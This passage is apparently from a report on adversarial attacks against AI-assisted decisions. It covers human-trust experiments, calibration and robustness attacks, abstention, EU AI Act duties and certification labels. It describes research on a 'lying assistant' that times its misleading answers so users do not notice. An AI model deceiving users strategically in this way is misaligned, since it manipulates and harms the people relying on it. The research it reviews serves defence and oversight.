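Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, studied how an attacker could lower people's trust in an AI. They asked 225 people online to identify birds in photographs with help from an AI that was normally 96% accurate. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. In the first 16 photographs, the researchers used an evasion attack to make the AI wrong five times. They attacked either random photographs or ones where they expected people to be confident. They estimated confidence from how much 179 people in an earlier test had agreed on similar photographs. The AI was right about all of the last ten photographs, which were not attacked.

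The paper describes this as a difference in the timing of attacks, but it compares which photographs the attacker chose, not when the errors came. The choice of photographs matters because people often judge an AI by whether it agrees with them when they are sure. Someone who knows what a gull looks like will notice when the AI calls one a sparrow, but may not notice a mistake about a bird they could not have named.

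People who had seen errors on the easier photographs later agreed with the AI less often (p = 0.031). The AI was right on every later photograph, so every rejection of its answer was underreliance. These participants also reported lower trust, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). How wrong the AI's answer looked, at least as the researchers' software measured it, made no significant difference.

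These effects were small. The choice of photographs explained about 2% of the variation in people's behaviour. The measure that differed between groups also counts cases where people had already picked the AI's answer. When Lu and colleagues looked only at how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it, they found no significant difference. Every group also experienced five errors, so the experiment cannot measure how much the attacks reduced trust in total.

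The researchers then designed software that estimates a user's trust from the answers they accept and reject, and attacks when the expected gain exceeds the loss. It beat simpler strategies, but only against simulated users.

Both kinds of attacker need to know when people can recognise an error. The lying assistant avoids lying at those times to keep its influence, while the attacker who wants people to give up chooses those times to cause errors.

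### Why early and obvious errors cost more

A simple rule, adapted from the psychological model in *Learning to Lie*, shows how a few errors can do more damage than their number suggests. Let *s* be the number of right answers a user has seen, *f* the number of errors they have noticed, and *w* how much an error counts compared with a right answer. Then

trust = (4 + *s*) / (5 + *s* + *wf*).

The 4 and the 5 give the user a starting trust of 0.8. The user relies on the system while trust is at least 0.7. Below that, the user works out the answer alone but still learns whether the system was right. The numbers are invented for illustration. In each row of the table, the system makes two errors in 20 answers.

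| The two errors | Wrong answers the user relies on | Right answers the user does without |
|---|---|---|
| First two answers, obvious (*w* = 3) | 1 | 13 |
| First two answers, less obvious (*w* = 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Last two answers, obvious (*w* = 3) | 2 | 0 |
| First two answers, unnoticed | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, trust falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and then to 0.36, and it rises back above 0.7 only after 13 right answers. In the third row, 18 right answers first raise trust to 0.96, so two obvious errors lower it only to 0.76 and the user keeps relying on the system. In the last row, the user mistakes both errors for right answers, so the errors raise trust.

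The system is 90% accurate in all four rows. An attacker who wants people to abandon it should cause obvious errors early, while one who wants them to act on wrong answers should cause errors later or choose errors people will not recognise.

### Slow recovery after confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured how people recover from such errors. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10¢ on that decision and then learned the result. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

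One group saw only AI answers whose stated confidence was a fair guide to whether they were right. Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers given with high confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. The second group bet 5¢ on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7¢ and 89% in the first group. Right answers given with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

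A further experiment varied the number of confident errors.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet on the last 20 questions | Winnings after the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

People who saw five errors won 49¢ less afterwards than those who saw none. Nobody could lose more than 50¢ on five questions, so the lasting effect on their behaviour cost about as much as the errors could have directly. The figures are noisy, since people who saw three errors won more than those who saw one, and the drop in bets after a single error was not statistically significant.

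Over the last 20 questions, the five-error group judged 90% of answers correctly, close to the 92% in the group without errors. They had learned to read the confidence figures again but still bet less. They were betting on their own judgement of each answer, so a low bet may reflect doubt about themselves as well as about the AI. The average session lasted under seven minutes, which is too short to show whether trust would return after a night's sleep or a week without errors.

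Distrust also spread from one type of question to the other. When only the mathematics answers or only the trivia answers were confidently wrong, people lowered their bets on both types, by 0.94¢ on the type that had failed and 0.53¢ on the other. An attacker who can corrupt only one function of a system might therefore make people abandon the others too.

### Including people in robustness tests

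If each output changes how people treat the next one, testing a model on separate inputs misses part of an attack's effect. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that robustness tests should include the user's response. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with people, though they may have missed some because they used software to narrow the list before checking it by hand. They point out that even when an attack fools the model, the user may still reject the output. Testing the model alone can therefore exaggerate the danger, or understate it if a run of good answers has taught users to stop checking.

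To show what such a test could look like, they simulated ten decisions in a row. After each one, the user's reliance moves towards the system's latest performance:

new reliance = 0.8 × old reliance + 0.2 × latest performance.

The simulated user accepts the system's answers while reliance is at least 0.7. Two attacks did more damage than a larger number of attacks, because repeated errors drove the user to decide alone. The best plan for the attacker was to attack the first and last decisions, which gave the user's trust time to recover in between. Attacking twice in a row was the least effective plan.

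The simulated user is much less patient than the rule in the earlier illustration implies. Under that rule, a long good record offsets the first late error, so the second succeeds as well.

Even within the simulation, the best plan depends on fine details. In the comparison of two-attack plans, reliance starts at 0.80 and an attacked answer scores 0.3, so by the formula a first attack lowers reliance to exactly 0.70. Sound answers score 0.7, so they keep reliance at 0.70, just high enough for the last attack to work. If the user's threshold were 0.71, the user would stop relying on the model for good after the first attack, and the last one would fail. Fan and colleagues vary the threshold and the accuracy of both user and model in other tests. The study had no human participants, and they acknowledge that they simplify human behaviour.

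This is a serious difficulty for their proposal, but the tests should still include people. *Learning to Lie* shows the same problem with real players. A company testing its assistant only against the psychological attacker would have found no significant harm, but the neural-network attacker did significant damage to similar teams. Testers should try several models of the user, report the worst result, and confirm it with people. A pass would then show only that the attackers they tried had failed.

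### Feedback and track records

Telling users how each decision turned out can limit both kinds of attack, but it doesn't prevent them. The bird experiment never revealed the right answers, which could have shown people that the AI was right on all ten later photographs. The trivia players got immediate, perfect feedback and still lost points. A lender or a doctor may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. Slow feedback would also hamper the attacker in *Learning to Lie*, which planned its lies from an accurate record of who had been right.

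A track record can summarise the feedback, but an overall score is easy to manipulate. Suppose an assistant agrees with a team on 80 decisions that everyone gets right, and is right on only five of the 20 where the team is divided. It is right 85% of the time overall, but only 25% of the time when its advice could change the outcome. Counting only the divided cases would expose an assistant that earns trust by agreeing with people who already know the answer.

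Separate records for each kind of task would also help a sound system after an attack. If only the mathematics answers had failed, people could see from the record that the trivia answers were as good as ever and would have a reason to keep using them. But results accumulate slowly in narrow categories, and four or five are weak evidence. An attacker can also behave well on small decisions and wait for a large one, so a good record on $10 purchases does not justify skipping the check on a $10,000 purchase.

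The two attacks need different responses from the interface. *Adjust for Trust* found that slowing the interaction down reduced overreliance but not underreliance. A pause might therefore help when users trust an assistant too much, but it probably would not get them to return to one they had wrongly stopped using.

### Detecting that an assistant has changed

A system's operator can often see a pattern that a single user cannot. In the bird experiment, an AI that was normally 96% accurate made five errors in 16 photographs. At its usual error rate, the chance of five or more errors is about 0.03%, so anyone who knew the right answers could have told that something had changed. The errors were also suspicious because they fell on easy cases, which the attacker chose, while ordinary mistakes tend to fall on hard ones.

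An assistant that mixes lies with true answers is harder to catch by counting its wrong answers. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave language models records of the trivia games, without the questions, and asked whether the AI was working against the team. With five or ten rounds to judge from, the best models were right about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only one round, models without special training classified every assistant as helpful.

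After training on 50 examples, one small model caught every hostile round but also flagged about 18% of the harmless ones. The researchers therefore waited for several flags before accusing the assistant, and accuracy peaked at about 78% with a threshold of three. At that threshold, if false flags occur independently, the detector would accuse about a quarter of honest assistants within ten rounds and 85% within 25. To avoid eventually accusing every assistant, a practical detector would have to count only recent flags.

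The models were also given the players' division of points, so they may partly have detected the players' own growing suspicion. That would make the detector less useful early in an attack, when people need it most. Musaffar and colleagues have not tested the detector in a live game or against an attacker who knows about it, and they recommend adding it to other safeguards. A flag could, for example, prompt a person to investigate.

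### Announcing that an attack is over

Users who still distrust a system after its operator has fixed it lose the benefit of its sound answers. Research on how to regain their trust comes mostly from experiments with robots that made ordinary mistakes. In one, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a delivery robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell below its starting level, to 57.0, after a failure.

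What the operator says after a failure has some effect on trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which detailed explanations of a failure restored trust better than a general acknowledgement. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study in which the most effective explanation blamed an outside cause, although a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations found mixed results. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies that accept responsibility can work better than denials, but all these messages lose their effect as failures accumulate, and a broken promise leaves less trust than a simpler message would have.

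After an attack, the operator can truthfully blame an outside attacker and also accept responsibility, because its own defences failed. An honest notice would list the affected functions and dates, and explain what the operator has changed and what it still does not know. It should not promise that there will be no more attacks. It should also let users look up which of their own decisions were affected, because the bad advice may still be doing harm.

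Even when a notice is truthful, users have to take the operator's word for it. They could instead test the system by answering first for a while and then comparing their answers with the system's. Their trust could then recover through evidence, as it does in the illustration after 13 right answers, without exposing anyone to another error. But a trial period without errors cannot prove that the attack has ended, since the trivia assistant gave ten rounds of honest help before it started giving misleading answers. The operator still has to find out how the attacker got in and close that route.

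## Showing users how far a prediction can be relied on

The trivia players and the people identifying birds had to judge an AI mostly by its past answers. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can also show a confidence score with each new prediction. Suppose an insurer uses one to label photographs of damaged cars as repairable or beyond repair. A claims handler sees the label "beyond repair" with a score of 90%, and either accepts it or sends an inspector. The score is useful if it reflects the chance that the label is right, but a claimant may have altered the photograph to change both the label and the score.

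### Calibrated confidence

A classifier's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the classifier is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 80%, about 80 should be correct. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an overconfident weather model, which forecasts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time. A model's confidence can be calibrated even when a user's trust in the model is not, and vice versa.

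To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence and find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and gets 80 right, and makes another 100 at 90% confidence and gets 70 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 20 points, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 10 points.

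This average is a poor guide to an input that an attacker has chosen. Suppose the insurer's classifier labels 1,000 ordinary photographs with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. Claimants then submit ten altered photographs, and the classifier gets all ten wrong with the same confidence. Accuracy across all 1,010 photographs falls only to 89.1%, so the classifier still looks well calibrated, although its score is badly wrong for every altered photograph.

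Attackers can raise or lower a model's confidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows one slightly altered image that a network misclassified with 76% confidence and another that it classified correctly with only 2.3%. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Emde, Pinto and colleagues changed the confidence of an image classifier without changing any of its predicted labels. An attack that lowered confidence in the true labels raised the calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2%, and one that raised confidence in whatever the model predicted raised it to 23.7%. A company monitoring only accuracy would not have noticed either attack, yet users could reject correct predictions because of the first and accept wrong ones because of the second.

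Making a model harder to fool does not necessarily make its confidence scores reliable. In Emde's tests, adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, limited the damage from the attack, but the resulting model had a calibration error of 9.0% even before the attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that adversarial training made calibration worse across a broad set of image models, although it had helped in a smaller set of similar ones. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that altered prompts could also seriously distort the confidence that language models state in words.

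### Whether better scores change decisions

Nizri and colleagues tested how people respond to calibrated scores. In one experiment, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel after each one. In another, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then change their rating. After every decision, participants learned the outcome and rated their trust in the model.

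Calibrating the model cut its calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, but people's decisions followed its predictions about as closely as before. People may not notice a correction of that size over 20 cases, so the result does not show that they would ignore a larger one.

The researchers also adjusted the scores using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The weight they give to a stated probability *p* is

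*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States, which implies that people treat a stated 90% as about 79%. They compensated with an approximate inverse of the formula, so the screen shows about 94% when the calibrated probability is 80%.

Decisions followed these adjusted scores more closely than any others, although in the loan experiment the advantage over adjusted but uncalibrated scores was not significant. Trust ratings were no higher. Following a model more closely can both help and harm security, because a display that turns 80% into 94% probably makes people follow both correct and wrong predictions more closely, raising both *a* and *b*. The display also misleads anyone who takes 94% to mean that 94 in 100 such predictions are correct.

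The results from a comparison group are more encouraging. Its members saw similar adjusted scores, but the researchers had made the outcomes random, so the scores were worthless. This group gave the model the lowest trust ratings and followed it less closely than people whose adjusted scores were informative. However, its members had the advantage of learning every outcome immediately.

### How finely to show uncertainty

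A language model's answer can contain several claims, some more doubtful than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

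| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | *a* − *b*, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

None of the displays made people noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Word-by-word scores made people agree with the AI significantly more often (73.0% of the time, up from 67.4%), but they accepted more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones.

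Showing people a score for each reasoning step led them to search the web less often, on 24.7% of questions compared with 34.2% for people who saw no scores. They also opened fewer links, though the paper's figures for link use are inconsistent. They searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%). But an attacker who could make a false step look certain might steer people away from the searches that would expose it.

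The researchers had to calculate and draw the uncertainty differently for each display, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, an old model, and such scores are often too confident. Better scores might help people more, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that more detail alone would.

### An indicator of when to rely on AI

A system can also recommend whose judgement to follow. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, built an indicator from a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from rewards which choice works best in which circumstances. The indicator estimates the best decision from the details of a case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and their joint decision. It then marks each opinion as trustworthy if it matches that estimate and untrustworthy if it doesn't.

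Henrique and Santos report gains of 10 to 38%, calculated from the records of three earlier studies on speed dating, the risk that released defendants would break the terms of their release, and the diagnosis of bowel lesions. No user saw the indicator, so the gains depend on people always following it. In the main results, 10 to 38% appears to be the improvement over the AI working alone, while the improvement over the human–AI teams was about 14 to 51%.

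These figures also come from the best of three algorithms on each dataset. On the bowel data, the worst algorithm scored below the doctors working alone, so an organisation that chose the wrong algorithm could do harm. The indicator needs prompt, accurate feedback on whether each decision was right. If an insurer's classifier came under attack, the indicator could keep recommending it until inspections revealed the errors.

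### Two measures of robustness

Confidence scores come from the model that the attacker is trying to fool, so a defender also needs to test how well the model withstands attack. A security evaluation curve plots accuracy against attack strength, such as how much an attacker changes an image or how many corrupted examples they add to the training data. Xiong and colleagues explain that the curve can support a claim that accuracy falls by at most δ if attack strength is at most ε. Confident errors pose the greatest risk to users who see confidence scores, and Xiong and colleagues also cite an argument for testing with attacks that make the model as confident as possible in a wrong answer, instead of attacks that make the smallest change needed to cause an error.

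The curve covers only the attacks the testers tried. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), a model hardened against standard attacks performed poorly against one that targeted its uncertainty. Testers can reduce this problem by running every attack they have on each input and scoring the model on the most damaging result, but somebody may still invent a stronger attack.

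A robustness certificate guarantees that changing a particular input by less than a stated amount will not alter the model's prediction. One common method adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the model's predictions, which gives a guarantee with a small chance of error. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the prediction is both correct and guaranteed. For a given kind and size of change, the model's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the attacks tested.

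A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is right, and it usually does not cover the confidence score. Emde and colleagues developed limits on how far an attack can worsen calibration, and a training method that can improve those limits. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) estimated similar limits for 11 medical image tasks without retraining the models. These limits held for about 90 to 99% of confidence groups when the test images resembled the earlier data. For one older type of model on less similar images, they held for only 23 to 57%.

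The limits were also loose, typically 30 to 50 percentage points from the measured calibration error. A doctor could do little with a score of 90% that might be wrong by 40 points. The method estimates how fast confidence changes at the original image and assumes the rate holds nearby, so it is less strict than a true guarantee. Fillioux and colleagues call the work exploratory.

### Turning a curve into an instruction

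A claims handler cannot use a curve directly, because nobody can tell from a photograph how strongly an attacker has altered it. But the handler can see where the photograph came from. Suppose the insurer's tests give these results:

| Largest change to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 8 | 15% |

An inspection costs $100 and a wrong label costs $2,000, so inspecting is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 5%. Claimants can send a photograph through the insurer's app, which does not let them edit the file, or upload one from elsewhere. The error rate for app photographs is 2%, so the handler can accept the label without an inspection.

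For uploads, the insurer also has to estimate how many claimants cheat. If 5% of uploads contain changes of size 8, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 85%, or about 6.2%. Accepting every label would then cost an average of $123 per photograph, which is more than an inspection costs. Inspecting uploads becomes worthwhile once about 3.6% of them contain such changes.

The instruction could therefore be: "Accept labels for app photographs. Send an inspector for uploads, whatever the confidence score." The handler shouldn't rely on the score for uploads because a claimant who can change the label may also be able to raise the score. If the insurer could limit changes to size 2 or less, the handler could accept uploads too, since the error rate would be 4% even if every claimant cheated. But the 4% is based on tested accuracy, and if certified accuracy at size 2 were 70%, a stronger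 attack might raise the error rate to 30%.

If a certificate for a single photograph covered changes up to size 2, a claimant who had made only changes that small could not have altered the label. The certificate would not protect against a claimant who had made larger changes.

Neither measure covers attacks outside the test, such as painting a dent on the car or photographing a different car. A curve for altered photographs does not show whether someone poisoned the training data, and neither measure detects software that changes the label on the handler's screen. Claimants who learned that handlers trust the app would also try to use it to cheat, so the insurer would need to inspect some app photographs at random.

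No published experiment appears to have shown users how robust a system is under attack, rather than how accurate or confident it is, and then measured what they did. This is not surprising, since few of the attack papers that Fan and colleagues reviewed dealt with people. The phishing experiments suggest that a robustness figure alone might raise trust ratings without changing behaviour, while the truck experiment suggests that a short instruction could work better.

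A test could use two classifiers that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differ in robustness. Some handlers would see the curve, some would get an instruction based on it, and some would get neither. If the information helped, handlers with the less robust classifier would reject more wrong labels without rejecting many more right ones.

### Letting the classifier abstain

Designers can have the classifier withhold doubtful predictions instead of asking users to interpret a score. This is called abstention or selective prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes passing such cases to a human expert or a more powerful model, or collecting more data. Developers usually assume that when the classifier abstains, people decide as they would have without the AI.

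In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians treating simulated patients with breathing failure. An AI estimated the chance of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For half the clinicians, the AI showed all its predictions. For the rest, it withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

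| For predictions the AI got wrong or withheld | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstention removed the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the AI's silence about a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though the researchers had made them confirm that it did not mean this. People treat a phishing detector's silence similarly, but here the AI had announced that it was abstaining. Clinicians who had used such tools before returned to their original accuracy, though that comparison was exploratory. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed to the missed treatments.

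The experiment gave abstention an unrealistic advantage. The researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real classifier has to use its own uncertainty to decide when to abstain, and an attacker can manipulate that uncertainty. If the insurer's classifier abstained below 80% confidence, a wrong label with 99% confidence would still reach the handler. An attacker could also lower the confidence scores of honest claims until the inspectors had too much work.

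Abstention can also affect groups unequally. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about groups under-represented in their data, so people in those groups receive AI-assisted decisions less often. It cites evidence that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups.

### Sending cases to the right person

In some systems, a second model sends each case to either the classifier or one of several experts, which gives attackers another target. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked such a system on an image task, and its accuracy fell from 72.8% to 17.2%. The accuracy of a hardened version fell from 67.0% to 49.8%. When the attack steered cases to the weakest expert, the original system scored 13.4% and the hardened one 64.8%. The experts were simulated, so these results do not show whether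 a real expert would notice an odd case and pass it on.

The insurer could avoid this weakness by sending every upload to an inspector instead of letting a model choose. A claimant could then no longer avoid inspection by altering pixels, and would have to defeat the app instead. The insurer would have to inspect many honest claims, which is worth the cost only if uploads are fairly rare or errors are expensive.

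### Deciding before seeing the prediction

Requiring handlers to record their own judgement before seeing the classifier's answer would stop them from adopting that answer without thinking about the case themselves. It would also reveal disagreements, which are a good reason to inspect. The bowel study that Henrique and Santos reused followed this order. Its 21 specialists were right about 80% of the time before seeing the AI's advice and 85% afterwards, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The dataset has no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show whether deciding first helped.

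Deciding first does not stop a determined attacker. The trivia players had answered every question before the lying assistant advised them, and it still lowered their scores. Requiring a first judgement on every claim would also lose the insurer much of the time the classifier was meant to save, so it makes more sense to require one only for expensive claims, from handlers who know enough about cars to make it.

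### Lowering the displayed confidence

The insurer could also run a program that lowers the confidence score when it detects an unusual photograph. The handler would still see the prediction but would have a reason to check it. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) gives some technical support for this idea, though its test did not involve users. A model trained to give better uncertainty estimates was more accurate under a strong set of attacks than the models it was compared with, had a lower calibration error, and was better at flagging its own mistakes.

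People might not respond to a lower score as the insurer wants. In Villavicencio's experiment, a score for the whole answer made people less sure of their own decisions but did not significantly reduce their agreement with the AI. A claimant could also alter a photo in a way that the program does not flag as unusual, and the program might flag an honest claimant's photo because it was taken with an old camera.

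A lower number also doesn't show the reason for the doubt. A score of 60% could mean that the damage is hard to assess, in which case a more experienced handler might be able to decide from the same photograph. It could also mean that someone may have edited the photograph. The screen should then show a message that the photograph looks unusual and that the confidence score may not apply, with a request for the handler to get a new photograph through the app.

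## What EU disclosure duties and certificates tell users

The insurer could write an instruction for its claims handlers because it had tested its own classifier. An organisation that buys a model usually has to rely on the developer's tests. In the European Union, the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to disclose some of their test results. Users may see only a conformity mark or certificate, which indicates that the system meets legal or technical requirements.

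High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. They also include safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

### What the Act requires

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider must supply instructions that give the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the deployer can expect, and describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels.

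Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs or performance, and lists poisoned training data and adversarial inputs among the attacks to address where appropriate. The Act calls this resistance cybersecurity and uses "robustness" for coping with errors and faults. Researchers often use "robustness" for both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), for example, distinguishes adversarial from natural robustness. A good robustness figure in the instructions may therefore mean only that the system copes with problems such as a faulty sensor.

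The entry on cybersecurity could be vague because neither article sets a pass mark or specifies how strong the test attacks must be. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but that paragraph doesn't mention cybersecurity.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people assigned to oversee a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since most ordinary truck drivers who received only a warning kept driving through the attack. The article mentions overreliance but not underreliance, although pilots in the simulator studies switched off safety systems that still worked.

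Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then, and new copies of the same model, are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A provider could sell an old design for years without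 disclosing its test results, and might put off a security redesign because it would end the exemption.

### Who receives the information

Under Article 13, the deploying organisation receives the test results. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, but the organisation chooses those people. If a hospital assigns oversight to a manager, the nurse who uses the system may never see the test results. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. People must also be told when such a system helps make decisions about them, but neither notice has to mention attacks.

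Staff training could fill the gap, but the amending regulation also weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level.

The four articles would not cover most of the users in the earlier cases. A spam filter or coding assistant would not normally count as high-risk. Cars and aircraft come under their own safety laws, which are to adopt corresponding requirements later. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that people who use AI privately have no deployer duties. The instructions required by Article 13 are for deployers.

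Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider of a hospital's AI system can explain the bias, but the hospital controls the staffing and workload that leave nurses too little time to check its output.

### From a test result to the triage desk

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that sorts emergency patients into urgent cases and those who can wait. It uses pulse and blood pressure readings that monitors send over a wireless network. The provider tests how well the tool works if someone tampers with those readings. The tool finds 96% of urgent patients when the readings are unaltered, 94% when testers change them by up to 10%, and 58% when the changes are up to 20%.

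| Recipient | What reaches them | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The test results, and a warning that tampering with the wireless readings can hide urgent cases | Article 13 |
| The senior nurse who oversees the tool | Training, and the authority to override or stop it | Articles 14 and 26 |
| The nurse at the desk | Whatever the hospital passes on | None of its own, unless the hospital assigns this nurse oversight |
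| The patient | Notice that the hospital uses AI in triage | Article 26 |

The department sees 200 patients a day, of whom 20 are urgent. The tool normally misses about one urgent patient a day, but large changes to the readings would raise that to about eight. Measuring every patient by hand would prevent this, but at two minutes each it would take nearly seven hours of nursing time a day.

The test results suggest a rule that takes less work. Changes of up to 10% do little harm, so the nurse only has to detect larger ones. The instruction at the desk could be: "If the ticket number ends in 7, take pulse and blood pressure by hand. If either differs from the screen by more than 10%, measure again. If it still differs, stop using the tool, triage by hand and call the duty manager."

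This takes about 40 minutes a day, and the nurse doesn't need to know what an adversarial input is. If an attacker made large changes to the readings of all 20 urgent patients, the nurse would have about an 89% chance of measuring at least one of them that day. But some urgent patients could wait too long before the check exposed the attack, so the nurse should also override the tool whenever a patient looks seriously ill.

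The Act does not require the hospital to write anything this specific. A hospital could train its senior nurse, file the provider's instructions and give staff at the desk only a general reminder that AI can make mistakes.

### Experiments with certification labels

A label is easier to read than a set of instructions. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland about hypothetical AI systems. Each person chose one high-stakes system, such as a tool for hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes system, such as a route planner, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing certificate, and rated the same systems again as if the systems had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones.

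Part of the increase may have come from the study's design. Between the two ratings, participants answered questions about the label's merits, so they could guess what the researchers expected, and no comparison group rated the systems twice without a label. The survey also did not vary the quality of the systems, so it could not show whether participants trusted better systems more.

The label covers 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment. Scharowski and colleagues give encrypting data in transit as an example of a security criterion. Encryption stops eavesdroppers but does not stop a model from misreading an altered input. Some of the 12 people they interviewed raised a similar problem, saying that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

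Later studies found less consistent effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood these the least. In Dorsch and Deroy's *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. The word "trustworthy" did not change their judgements of particular driving scenarios. It did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, although the choice of word has no effect on a car's security.

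One experiment did take the system's performance into account. According to OwnYourAI's summary of *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first raised their trust and made them less vigilant, but these effects faded once they had used the system, and its reliability then mattered more. This is reassuring where users can see errors, but less so for a poisoned coding assistant, because code that runs would seem to confirm the certificate.

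*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites earlier research which found that labels can raise trust when a system falls below a certain level of trustworthiness. If this holds generally, labels could have the most effect on trust in the systems that users should be most careful with.

Warning labels may not protect people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used an AI that tended to flatter them. The stronger warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, and did little to reduce the influence of the AI's advice.

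### Labels that treat strong and weak systems alike

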